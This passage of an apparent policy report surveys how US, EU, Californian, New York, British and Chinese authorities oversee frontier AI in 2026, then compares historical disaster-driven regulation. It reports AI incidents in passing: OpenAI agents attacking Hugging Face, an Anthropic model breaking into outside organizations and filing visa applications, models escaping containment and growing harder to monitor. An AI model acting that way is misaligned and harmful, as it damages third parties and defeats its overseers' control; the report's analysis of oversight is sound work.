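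On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to oversee this work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairmen are Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

The task force soon tried to go beyond voluntary promises. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, none of which went through. The next day, Clayton and the vice chairmen ordered AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote in a statement that *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints in full. But the four officials cited no statute and named no penalty in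 the statement.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or regulations at its first official meeting on October 15. Its members adopted a charter that gives them until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. They also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system through which companies can warn the government of problems.

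The accord originally had no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee that reviews its compliance.

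As Stan notes, the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. They also did not fully define the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if its auditor had not begun work and the standards it wrote for itself were lenient.

A company that falsely told the public it had hired an independent auditor could still face a deception case under Section 5. Ferguson, as the FTC's chairman, would have a say in whether to bring it.

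### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Its author, Conner, concedes that no single step creates such a system. But officials stopped Anthropic's models, which every developer saw, asked another company to delay its release, cleared that release, and then wrote secret rules for later ones.

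Conner's main complaint is that Congress never approved the system and that a president could use it to reward friends. Conner imagines the White House giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or delaying a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. Conner does not object to the government restricting a dangerous model, and thinks another administration might also have restricted Mythos.

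The R Street Institute, arguing from the opposite side, similarly describes the letter as the mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed, applied with even less process. But it thinks every software product has flaws that need patching, and it fears that foreign customers will stop relying on American models if Washington can switch them off without explanation.

The administration rejects the label, pointing to the order's explicit language against licensing. An official told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". Mayer Brown also considers a narrower reading of the letter, in which Commerce was responding to the offensive abilities of particular models rather than claiming power over AI models in general.

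The evidence for a licensing system is strong for June and July but weaker afterward. OpenAI delayed a major release until the government approved it, as a company would if it needed a license. But two companies in one month are too few to show that every later release needed permission. OpenAI called its delay a "short-term step", and the September accord does not require approval for releases. Because the August framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the practice continued.

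"Licensing" is also not quite the right word, because Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Even members of Congress had to ask Lutnick who could restore access and on what criteria. A bank that applies for a charter, by contrast, can read the requirements, and an agency that refuses must give reasons that a court can review.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models days before the letter arrived. He wanted third-party assessments and protection against political favoritism. Rozenshtein likewise concludes that Congress must set the standards and the procedure if the federal government is going to control whether frontier models are available.

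### What the government could and could not stop

The table applies the four-part test to the main measures of 2026. Only the export letter carried legal penalties for refusal.

| Measure | Harm covered | Parties | When it applies | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Developers that volunteer | Before release to trusted partners | No penalty |
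| Export control letter | Use by foreign military intelligence | The company named in the letter | As soon as Commerce sends it | Fines or prison |
| September accord | Hacking and misaligned models | Six signatories | From December 31, 2026 | No penalty |
| October reporting demand | Incidents involving AI models | All AI companies | After an incident | No stated penalty |

The letter restricted only foreign nationals, but it accidentally cut off Americans too because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. A developer that checked every customer's passport could have kept selling to Americans. As companies get better at verifying nationality, export controls will become less useful for keeping a dangerous model off the American market.

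The honest developer in the earlier example is about to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The June review would not cover the model unless it was also good at hacking. Commerce could send an is-informed letter based on the risk of biological weapons, which is the power Just Security referred to. If the letter could cover remote use, which is in doubt, it could keep the model from foreign terrorists, but an American planning an attack at home could still legally use the model.

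Export controls are even less suited to preventing loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before OpenAI had released them to anyone. An agent that escapes onto another company's American servers has not necessarily been exported. Requiring a license for foreign customers also would not make the developer's test environment more secure.

The officials in charge also had other jobs. Clayton ran the intelligence agencies, Kessler policed exports, and the NSA's director decided which models were good enough at hacking to qualify for review. CAISI could test a model for other dangers, but it had no power to stop a release.

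## Has any government given an agency power over AI catastrophe?

The European Union has. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable AI models, test them, require safeguards and request their recall. Each of the other bodies in the table below lacks at least one part of a full mandate.

| Body | Harm covered | Parties bound | When it can act | What it can do |
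|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Large-scale harm, including weapons and loss of control | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Before and after release, though its reach over testing is disputed | Demand information and access, require mitigation or recall, fine |
| California's emergency services office and attorney general | Catastrophic risk, including bioweapons and loss of control | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | After a missing document, false statement, broken framework or unreported incident | Receive reports; sue for penalties |
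| New York's financial services department and attorney general | Much the same as California | Large frontier developers | From January 1, 2027 | Receive reports and write rules; sue for penalties |
| UK AI Security Institute | Serious risks from advanced AI | Nobody | When a developer agrees | Test and advise |
| CAISI | Mainly national security risks | Nobody | When a developer agrees | Test and advise |
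| Cyberspace Administration of China | Mainly forbidden content | Providers of AI services to the Chinese public | Before launch and afterward | Block or suspend a service |

### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The definition of systemic risk, printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety or society as a whole, so the Commission does not have to wait for an injury before acting. The definition doesn't mention bioweapons or loss of control, but the Act's preamble mentions both.

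The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> mathematical operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A computing cluster at the order's separate limit for clusters could do that much work in about 28 hours. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so a developer can argue that its large model is harmless. The rule, printed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, also lets the Commission add a smaller model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

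The systemic risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. Unlike Biden's order, the Act has no separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a specialized model that was excellent at designing viruses would probably not be covered.

Providers of models in the class have had four main duties since August 2025. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Code requires signatories to always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must keep adding safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable, but each company defines "acceptable" itself in a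 framework it sends to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign the Code and must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also "request" that a provider reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Despite the word "request", a provider that refuses can face the same fine.

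These sums are large enough to change a developer's incentives. In the earlier illustration, a developer that spent $1 billion to halve the risk of a catastrophe was left $0.75 billion worse off. If skipping the precaution guaranteed a fine of 3% of annual turnover, taking it would save money for any company with turnover above $25 billion.

In Europe, the honest developer from the earlier example would violate the Act by releasing its model without reducing the risk of helping someone make a pathogen, even if nobody ever misused the model. The Commission could then test the model and call for its recall. It could not stop the release by withholding permission, because the Act has no licensing step for general-purpose models.

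The EU also reversed the usual American order of priorities, since the AI Act's rules on catastrophe took effect before most of its rules on biased hiring and lending. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a proposal to delay the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring and credit tools, without changing the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. EU lawmakers adopted the delay in 2026. One of the delayed rules, which requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights, now takes effect on December 2, 2027. European privacy and discrimination law applies in the meantime.

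### The AI Office's first four months

The European Commission had planned to rely mostly on informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and to use its formal powers if the talks fell short. But the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

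Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It separately questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, so the first round of questions was only partly about catastrophe.

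On September 11, a European Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

Those incidents were OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the discovery that an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The scientific panel also contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that officials asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether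 it affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Officials also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a recall or a fine.

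The Commission has been slow compared with Italy's data protection authority, which took ten days to act against ChatGPT. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission had no enforcement powers when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it has a harder legal question to answer.

Both companies' models escaped during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. The Commission's best argument is probably that a company with models on the EU market must manage the risks of how it developed them. That argument is much weaker for an experimental model that the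 company never releases, and loss of control can begin with such a model.

The AI Office has practical weaknesses too. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, criticizes the most demanding duties for relying on companies' statements about themselves and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check them. A report cited by Lawfare found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office is also part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States, so it would be less protected from pressure to spare an American company than Europe's data protection authorities, which are legally independent.

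### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. It defines the harm more concretely than Europe does. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists the ways this could happen, including expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control.

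SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement is one of the law's more valuable provisions because the summaries could reveal a danger before a model is released.

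Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Under the final text, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so that clause would not have required a report. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls and might apply to some escapes.

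Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). An earlier draft set the cap at $10 million. In the illustration above, a developer would have to commit 750 violations before the penalties exceeded what it saved by skipping the precaution.

Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a model's alarming test results and follows its own framework can still release the model if the framework allows it. The law gives neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the attorney general the power to block the release.

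State legislators had tried to go further. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature approved a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but dropped it in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the Act that December. Officials in both states instead accepted a requirement that developers disclose dangers.

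The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers, that can write rules and must publish annual reports. This office will come closer to a dedicated frontier AI regulator than anything in California. The department has experience turning broad laws into specific duties, having written detailed cybersecurity rules for banks in 2017.

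Neither law had led to any recorded penalties by early December 2026. However, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that the state opened a formal investigation in August into OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack, and served a subpoena in late September. The state's November lawsuit relied mainly on laws far older than SB 53.

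The older laws may be easier to use than SB 53, which bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses a developer that made a reasonable statement in good faith. California's unfair competition law does not require proof that a company meant to mislead anyone.

The federal government could also weaken both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could pass a law that preempts them.

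### Testers without the power to compel

The British and American governments have some of the best testers of frontier models, but neither has given its testing body legal power over developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has said it is not a regulator. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that mostly develops measurements and voluntary technical standards.

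Both bodies get access by agreement. CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covering major models before and after release. A developer typically lets government testers query an unreleased model, and sometimes supplies a version with weaker safeguards so they can see what the model can do. The testers send their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix.

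Such cooperation can be useful. In 2025 OpenAI let both bodies test ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on websites. CAISI found a way for an attacker to take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other sites, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which a regulator with subpoena power but no biologists would probably have missed.

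But a developer may refuse any part of this. It can withhold the model's weights or its internal reasoning, allow only a few days for testing, or release the model despite a bad result. It can also withhold access until after the release. Google told Time magazine that it gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release in March 2025. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge, but it had broken no law.

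Testers who rely on a company's goodwill have a reason not to embarrass it, since it might exclude them next time. This risk is hard to measure because outsiders rarely see what the testers wanted to publish. Members of Congress have proposed binding powers for CAISI, and Britain was still debating an AI bill.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed that it could use export controls against a developer. This changed CAISI's position somewhat, because a company that refused CAISI now had to consider what another part of the same department might do. CAISI's own powers did not change.

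### China's review of chatbots

Unlike American and British testers, the Cyberspace Administration of China can block the public release of some AI services. Under interim measures that took effect on August 15, 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The agency had approved 346 services by the end of March 2025. Officials can also order a company to correct or suspend a service.

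They mostly review content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and theft of trade secrets. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. It must also prepare a set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.

A chatbot that gave out instructions for growing anthrax might fail under the headings on terrorism or national security. None of the 31 risks concerns a model that escapes its developer's control. The standard includes advice for companies to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but no test for them.

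A Chinese standards committee, guided by the country's cyberspace agency, published an AI governance framework in September 2025 that discusses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about biological weapons. The framework recommends precautions but does not make them binding.

The filing rules also exempt organizations that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore lose control of an experimental agent that it never had to file. Europe's research exemption creates a similar gap, but European officials can rely on a separate duty about development risks.

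### How new these powers are

No AI system had caused mass harm when EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act's systemic risk rules in December 2023, or when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no such rules, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT's release. Legislators were therefore able to base laws about AI catastrophe on forecasts and test results.

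Those laws are too new to show much about prevention. Europe's duties on developers began in August 2025, and California's in 2026. China's filing system is older, but vetting chatbots for political content is poor evidence of how an agency would handle a model that can design viruses. The European Commission has not yet decided whether it would recall a popular American model because of a test result, before anyone had been hurt.

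## Do new regulators appear only after disasters?

The EU and California wrote laws on AI catastrophe before one had happened, though most people expect regulation to follow a disaster. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that scholars commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this account, a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, and the outcry pushes elected officials to act. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, traces the pattern back to mining accidents, railroad accidents and cholera in the nineteenth century. If this account is right, the absence of an AI catastrophe is enough to explain why the US has no agency for one.

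The claim that new regulators appear only after disasters is hard to test because "crisis" can mean so many things. Carpenter and Sin's examples include the gas leak at Bhopal and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which made it easier to pass the first federal food and drug law in 1906. If a novel counts as a crisis, almost every law could be said to follow one. A stricter test counts only deaths or large financial losses that happened before the government acted.

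### Exploding steamboats

Steamboats were the first industry that the federal government regulated for safety, but Congress passed up several earlier chances to regulate them. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people, and the bill that followed failed. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study boilers, but Congress still rejected an inspection bill in 1832.

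In early 1838 the Senate passed a safety bill. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the House acted after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April and killed 151 people. The disaster therefore helped a bill that was already halfway through Congress.

The result, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, required federal judges to appoint inspectors, whom the boat owners paid $5 per inspection. It set no standard for a sound boiler. Apart from inspections, the law relied mostly on punishment after the fact. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could get ten years of hard labor, and in a lawsuit the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence. Few people sued, partly because many owners could not have paid, a weakness of liability that Shavell described in 1984.

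Congress tried again in August 1852. Seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the preceding eight months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. That figure may be too high, or may include many deaths outside the western rivers, where data from Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 explosion deaths in all of 1852. The 1852 act required passenger steamboats to meet detailed safety rules before they could get a license. Inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at up to one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the system, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*.

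Langlois and colleagues could not detect any effect of the 1838 law. From 1853 to 1860, however, explosions per mile traveled averaged a little over a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend. This is good evidence that prior regulation saved lives, but not that it was the main reason boats became safer. The explosion rate had already fallen by about 93% between 1825 and 1851 as builders improved their pumps, gauges and boilers. Langlois and colleagues suspect that the government's boiler research may have done more for safety than its rules. Disasters also continued despite inspection. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, killing well over a thousand people.

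Congress acted after steamboat travel had already become safer. The death rate per mile on the western rivers was more than twice as high in 1830 as in 1838, and almost ten times as high as in 1852. But far more people were traveling by 1838, so the yearly toll from explosions had risen from about 120 in 1830 to about 280.

### The drug law of 1938

Carpenter and Sin complained that the belief in crisis-driven regulation was so widespread that it had gone "virtually unexamined" (quoted in Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, *Recalibrating risk*, 2017). They examined the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. It is a good test because people usually credit the law to a mass poisoning, yet the bill was more than four years old when the poisoning happened.

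*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* is an account by Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill in the spring of 1933. The 1906 law let the FDA act against adulterated or mislabeled drugs only after they were on sale. The drafters strengthened that system but did not try to replace it. Cavers thought licensing would protect consumers much better, but that Congress would not have accepted it and the science might not have been ready.

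Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill on June 12, 1933, and later admitted he had not read all of it. Because the FDA could not legally spend money to lobby Congress, it assembled an exhibit of harmful and useless products, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* says that all the products were legal, including Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users.

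Drug makers fought the bill because it threatened their products, and publishers because it threatened their advertising revenue. Apple growers feared stricter limits on the lead and arsenic that pesticides left on fruit. In 1935 the Senate passed a weakened version, which the House revised the next year.

The two chambers then deadlocked over which agency should police drug advertising, a job the FTC already had and wanted to keep. Sam Rayburn, the House majority leader, said that in 23 years he had never seen anyone lobby harder on a bill than the FTC's members. In June 1936 the House rejected a compromise by 190 votes to 70, and the bill failed. In March 1938 Congress passed a separate law that kept drug advertising with the FTC and added the ban on unfair or deceptive practices to Section 5. The FTC used that ban in 2023 against Rite Aid's use of facial recognition.

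Copeland's bill passed the Senate again in March 1937, though Time's *The Senate* reported that it was still too weak for "earnest reformers". The House had not acted on it by the fall, when people began dying from a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide.

Sulfanilamide was a valuable new drug against bacterial infections. To sell it as a liquid, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical similar to antifreeze. The company's pharmacist checked the product's appearance, flavor and fragrance but not its safety. An animal test or a look at the published research would have revealed the danger.

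Cavers put the death toll from Massengill's elixir at 73 or more, and perhaps over 90. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children, and USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* gives 107 deaths. The FDA recovered almost all of the unused supply, but its only legal ground was mislabeling. An "elixir" had to contain alcohol, and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

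Cavers thought the disaster could have happened even if Congress had already passed the pending bill. The bill would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir, but only once it was on the market. After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman each introduced a measure on new drugs, and a House committee added a version of Chapman's to the main bill. A company now had to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If officials did not object, usually within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

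The deaths changed the content of the law fundamentally, because the FDA could now act before a drug reached anyone. Their effect on the bill's chances is less clear. The FDA describes the bill as "languishing" for five years, and USP calls it deadlocked until the scandal. Cavers seldom saw any reason to doubt that some new law would pass, and thought the fight was over how strong it would be. That fight continued after the deaths. In June 1938 the House passed a version that would have let a single district court block a food or drug regulation nationwide, which the apple growers wanted. The agriculture secretary had warned that keeping the old law would be better. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the provision, and President Roosevelt signed the bill on June 25.

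Cavers, who admits to being a biased judge, reports that most newspapers had ignored the bill, and that five months after it became law, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. This fits poorly with the usual story of public outcry. The deaths evidently influenced members of Congress even though most of the public wasn't following the legislation. They probably also sped up the bill, but without them Congress might well have passed a weaker law that didn't require approval for new drugs.

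### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the 1938 requirement to block thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. The United States had a small number of cases because the manufacturer gave doctors samples while it waited for approval.

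Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was going badly. In July 1962 the press reported what Kelsey had prevented. In October President Kennedy signed a version of Kefauver's bill that required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that myths about this episode led to decades in which the FDA obstructed useful drugs. In an excerpt on Econlib, they point out that thalidomide worked as intended but was unsafe. The 1938 law already covered safety, so the new efficacy requirement was not needed to stop it. They are right about that part of the law. But the 1962 law also ended automatic approval when the FDA failed to object in time, and it tightened the rules for testing drugs on people, which had been loose enough for American women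 to receive thalidomide.

### Crashes in the market and in the air

The stock market crash of October 1929 led to a new agency, but it took more than four and a half years. The value of stocks on the New York exchange fell from about $89 billion shortly before the crash to about $15 billion in mid-1932. Congress did little in response until voters had replaced the president and many of its members. In 1933 it passed a law that required companies to disclose their finances before selling securities to the public and put the FTC in charge. A second law created the SEC in June 1934.

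Aviation had a federal regulator from 1926, when the Air Commerce Act put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots and aircraft. Much of the young industry had asked for the law because it wanted the public to trust flying. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where controllers did not keep planes apart, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress first set up a temporary board to modernize air traffic control. In the spring of 1958, two more collisions, between airliners and military jets, killed about 60 people, and a bill for a new agency was introduced the day after the second one. That August, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency and gave it control of airspace for civilian and military planes.

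The CFPB also took over work from other agencies. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency for consumer finance in the summer of 2007, when risky mortgages were already failing but before the panic of September 2008. An official inquiry later found that nearly $11 trillion of household wealth had vanished and about four million families had lost their homes. Bank regulators had authority over many of the loans that failed, but they focused mainly on whether the banks were sound. In July 2010 Congress gave the new bureau most of the consumer protection powers of seven agencies.

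### Regulators that came first

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in August 1946, before anyone had built a nuclear power plant. The commission controlled all material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor. A 1954 law let private companies run reactors, but only with a license from the commission. The first large American nuclear power plant opened in 1957, so licensing was in place before any civilian reactor had hurt the public.

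Congress had more than a forecast to act on. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 had killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people. Everyone could see what the technology did when used deliberately, so it was easy to worry about accidents. The commission also had a serious flaw, because it was supposed to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress split those jobs in 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

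Genetic engineering got an oversight committee without a disaster, because alarmed scientists asked for one. By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. One worry was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people, since the species used in these experiments normally lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to suspend the riskiest experiments. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to set up a committee to oversee the field. The NIH did so that October, and in 1976 it issued binding guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

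The recombinant DNA committee was much weaker than the others. It had no statute of its own, and private companies without federal funding could ignore it, although most said they would comply. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate everyone doing this research, but passed none. The experiments caused no known epidemic, and the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe.

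Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority is the clearest case of a regulator that has legal power but was not created in response to a disaster. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born healthy in 1978. People worried about the moral status of embryos that doctors created in the laboratory and might use for research. A government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority in 1984. The next year, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time.

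That vote helped persuade scientists that regulation was better than a ban. They set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985, and Parliament passed a law to replace it in 1990. Since August 1991, a clinic or laboratory has needed a license to create human embryos, and nobody may grow one in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The law came 12 years after the first IVF birth, which is a long time by the standards of AI. The episode shows that an industry may ask for binding rules when it fears a ban.

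### What a disaster can do

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", sudden events that draw attention to a public problem. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why only some of them change policy. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a later conference paper (Birkland 2019), defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time.

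Birkland thinks a disaster can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but does not create a new policy by itself. He starts from John Kingdon's theory that an issue reaches the top of the political agenda when three things come together: a problem that people have noticed, a solution that somebody has already worked out, and a favorable political mood. A disaster supplies the problem and perhaps the mood. Advocates then have a short time to attach their solution to it.

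The cases above fit this well. When Congress already had a bill, it passed it quickly, about ten weeks after the *Moselle*, eight or nine months after the elixir deaths, and about three months after the thalidomide news. Creating the CFPB took 22 months from the panic of 2008, the Federal Aviation Agency 26 months from the Grand Canyon collision, and the SEC 55 months from the crash. Six cases are too few to prove the point, and a new agency may simply take longer to design. Still, the frontier AI bills pending in Congress in December 2026 would give lawmakers something to pass quickly after a disaster.

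A ready solution may fit the problem badly, as Kefauver's bill partly did. Birkland used to think that focusing events taught policymakers about the real causes of a problem, but now considers that view incomplete at best. A large event becomes a symbol that each side interprets to suit its goals. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, countries drew different conclusions about the safety of their own reactors.

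Birkland also concedes that nobody can tell how much an event mattered until its effects appear, and usually looks for them over about two years. By that standard, nobody can say until mid-2028 what effect OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had on American law. The attack was rare and harmful, but it may fade from public attention because it produced no deaths or vivid pictures.

### The disasters and agencies that nobody counts

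Lists of agencies and the disasters behind them are misleading because people compile them by starting from a famous agency and looking backward for a cause. This leaves out disasters that produced no agency. In the conclusion to *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, Balleisen and colleagues suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of such disasters, though Katrina is debatable because Congress rewrote the disaster agency's statute in 2006. Governments sometimes respond only for show, and they may also reorganize without a new law. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the interior secretary signed an order breaking up the agency that had overseen offshore drilling.

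Balleisen and colleagues also name a regulatory change that didn't follow a crisis, the acid rain program that Congress created in 1990. They acknowledge that they mostly chose cases in which change had followed a crisis, because they were studying how regulation changes after a crisis, not how often. We therefore can't tell from their book whether regulatory change requires a disaster.

Suppose 100 of 500 dangerous industries have a disaster. Ten of those 100 get a new agency, and so do ten of the other 400. A disaster then quadruples the chance of a new agency, from 2.5% to 10%, but 90% of disasters don't lead to one, and half of the new agencies appear without a disaster. If a historian remembers nine of the ten agencies that followed a disaster but only three of the ten that didn't, three quarters of the agencies the historian remembers will have followed a disaster, compared with half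 of all the new agencies.

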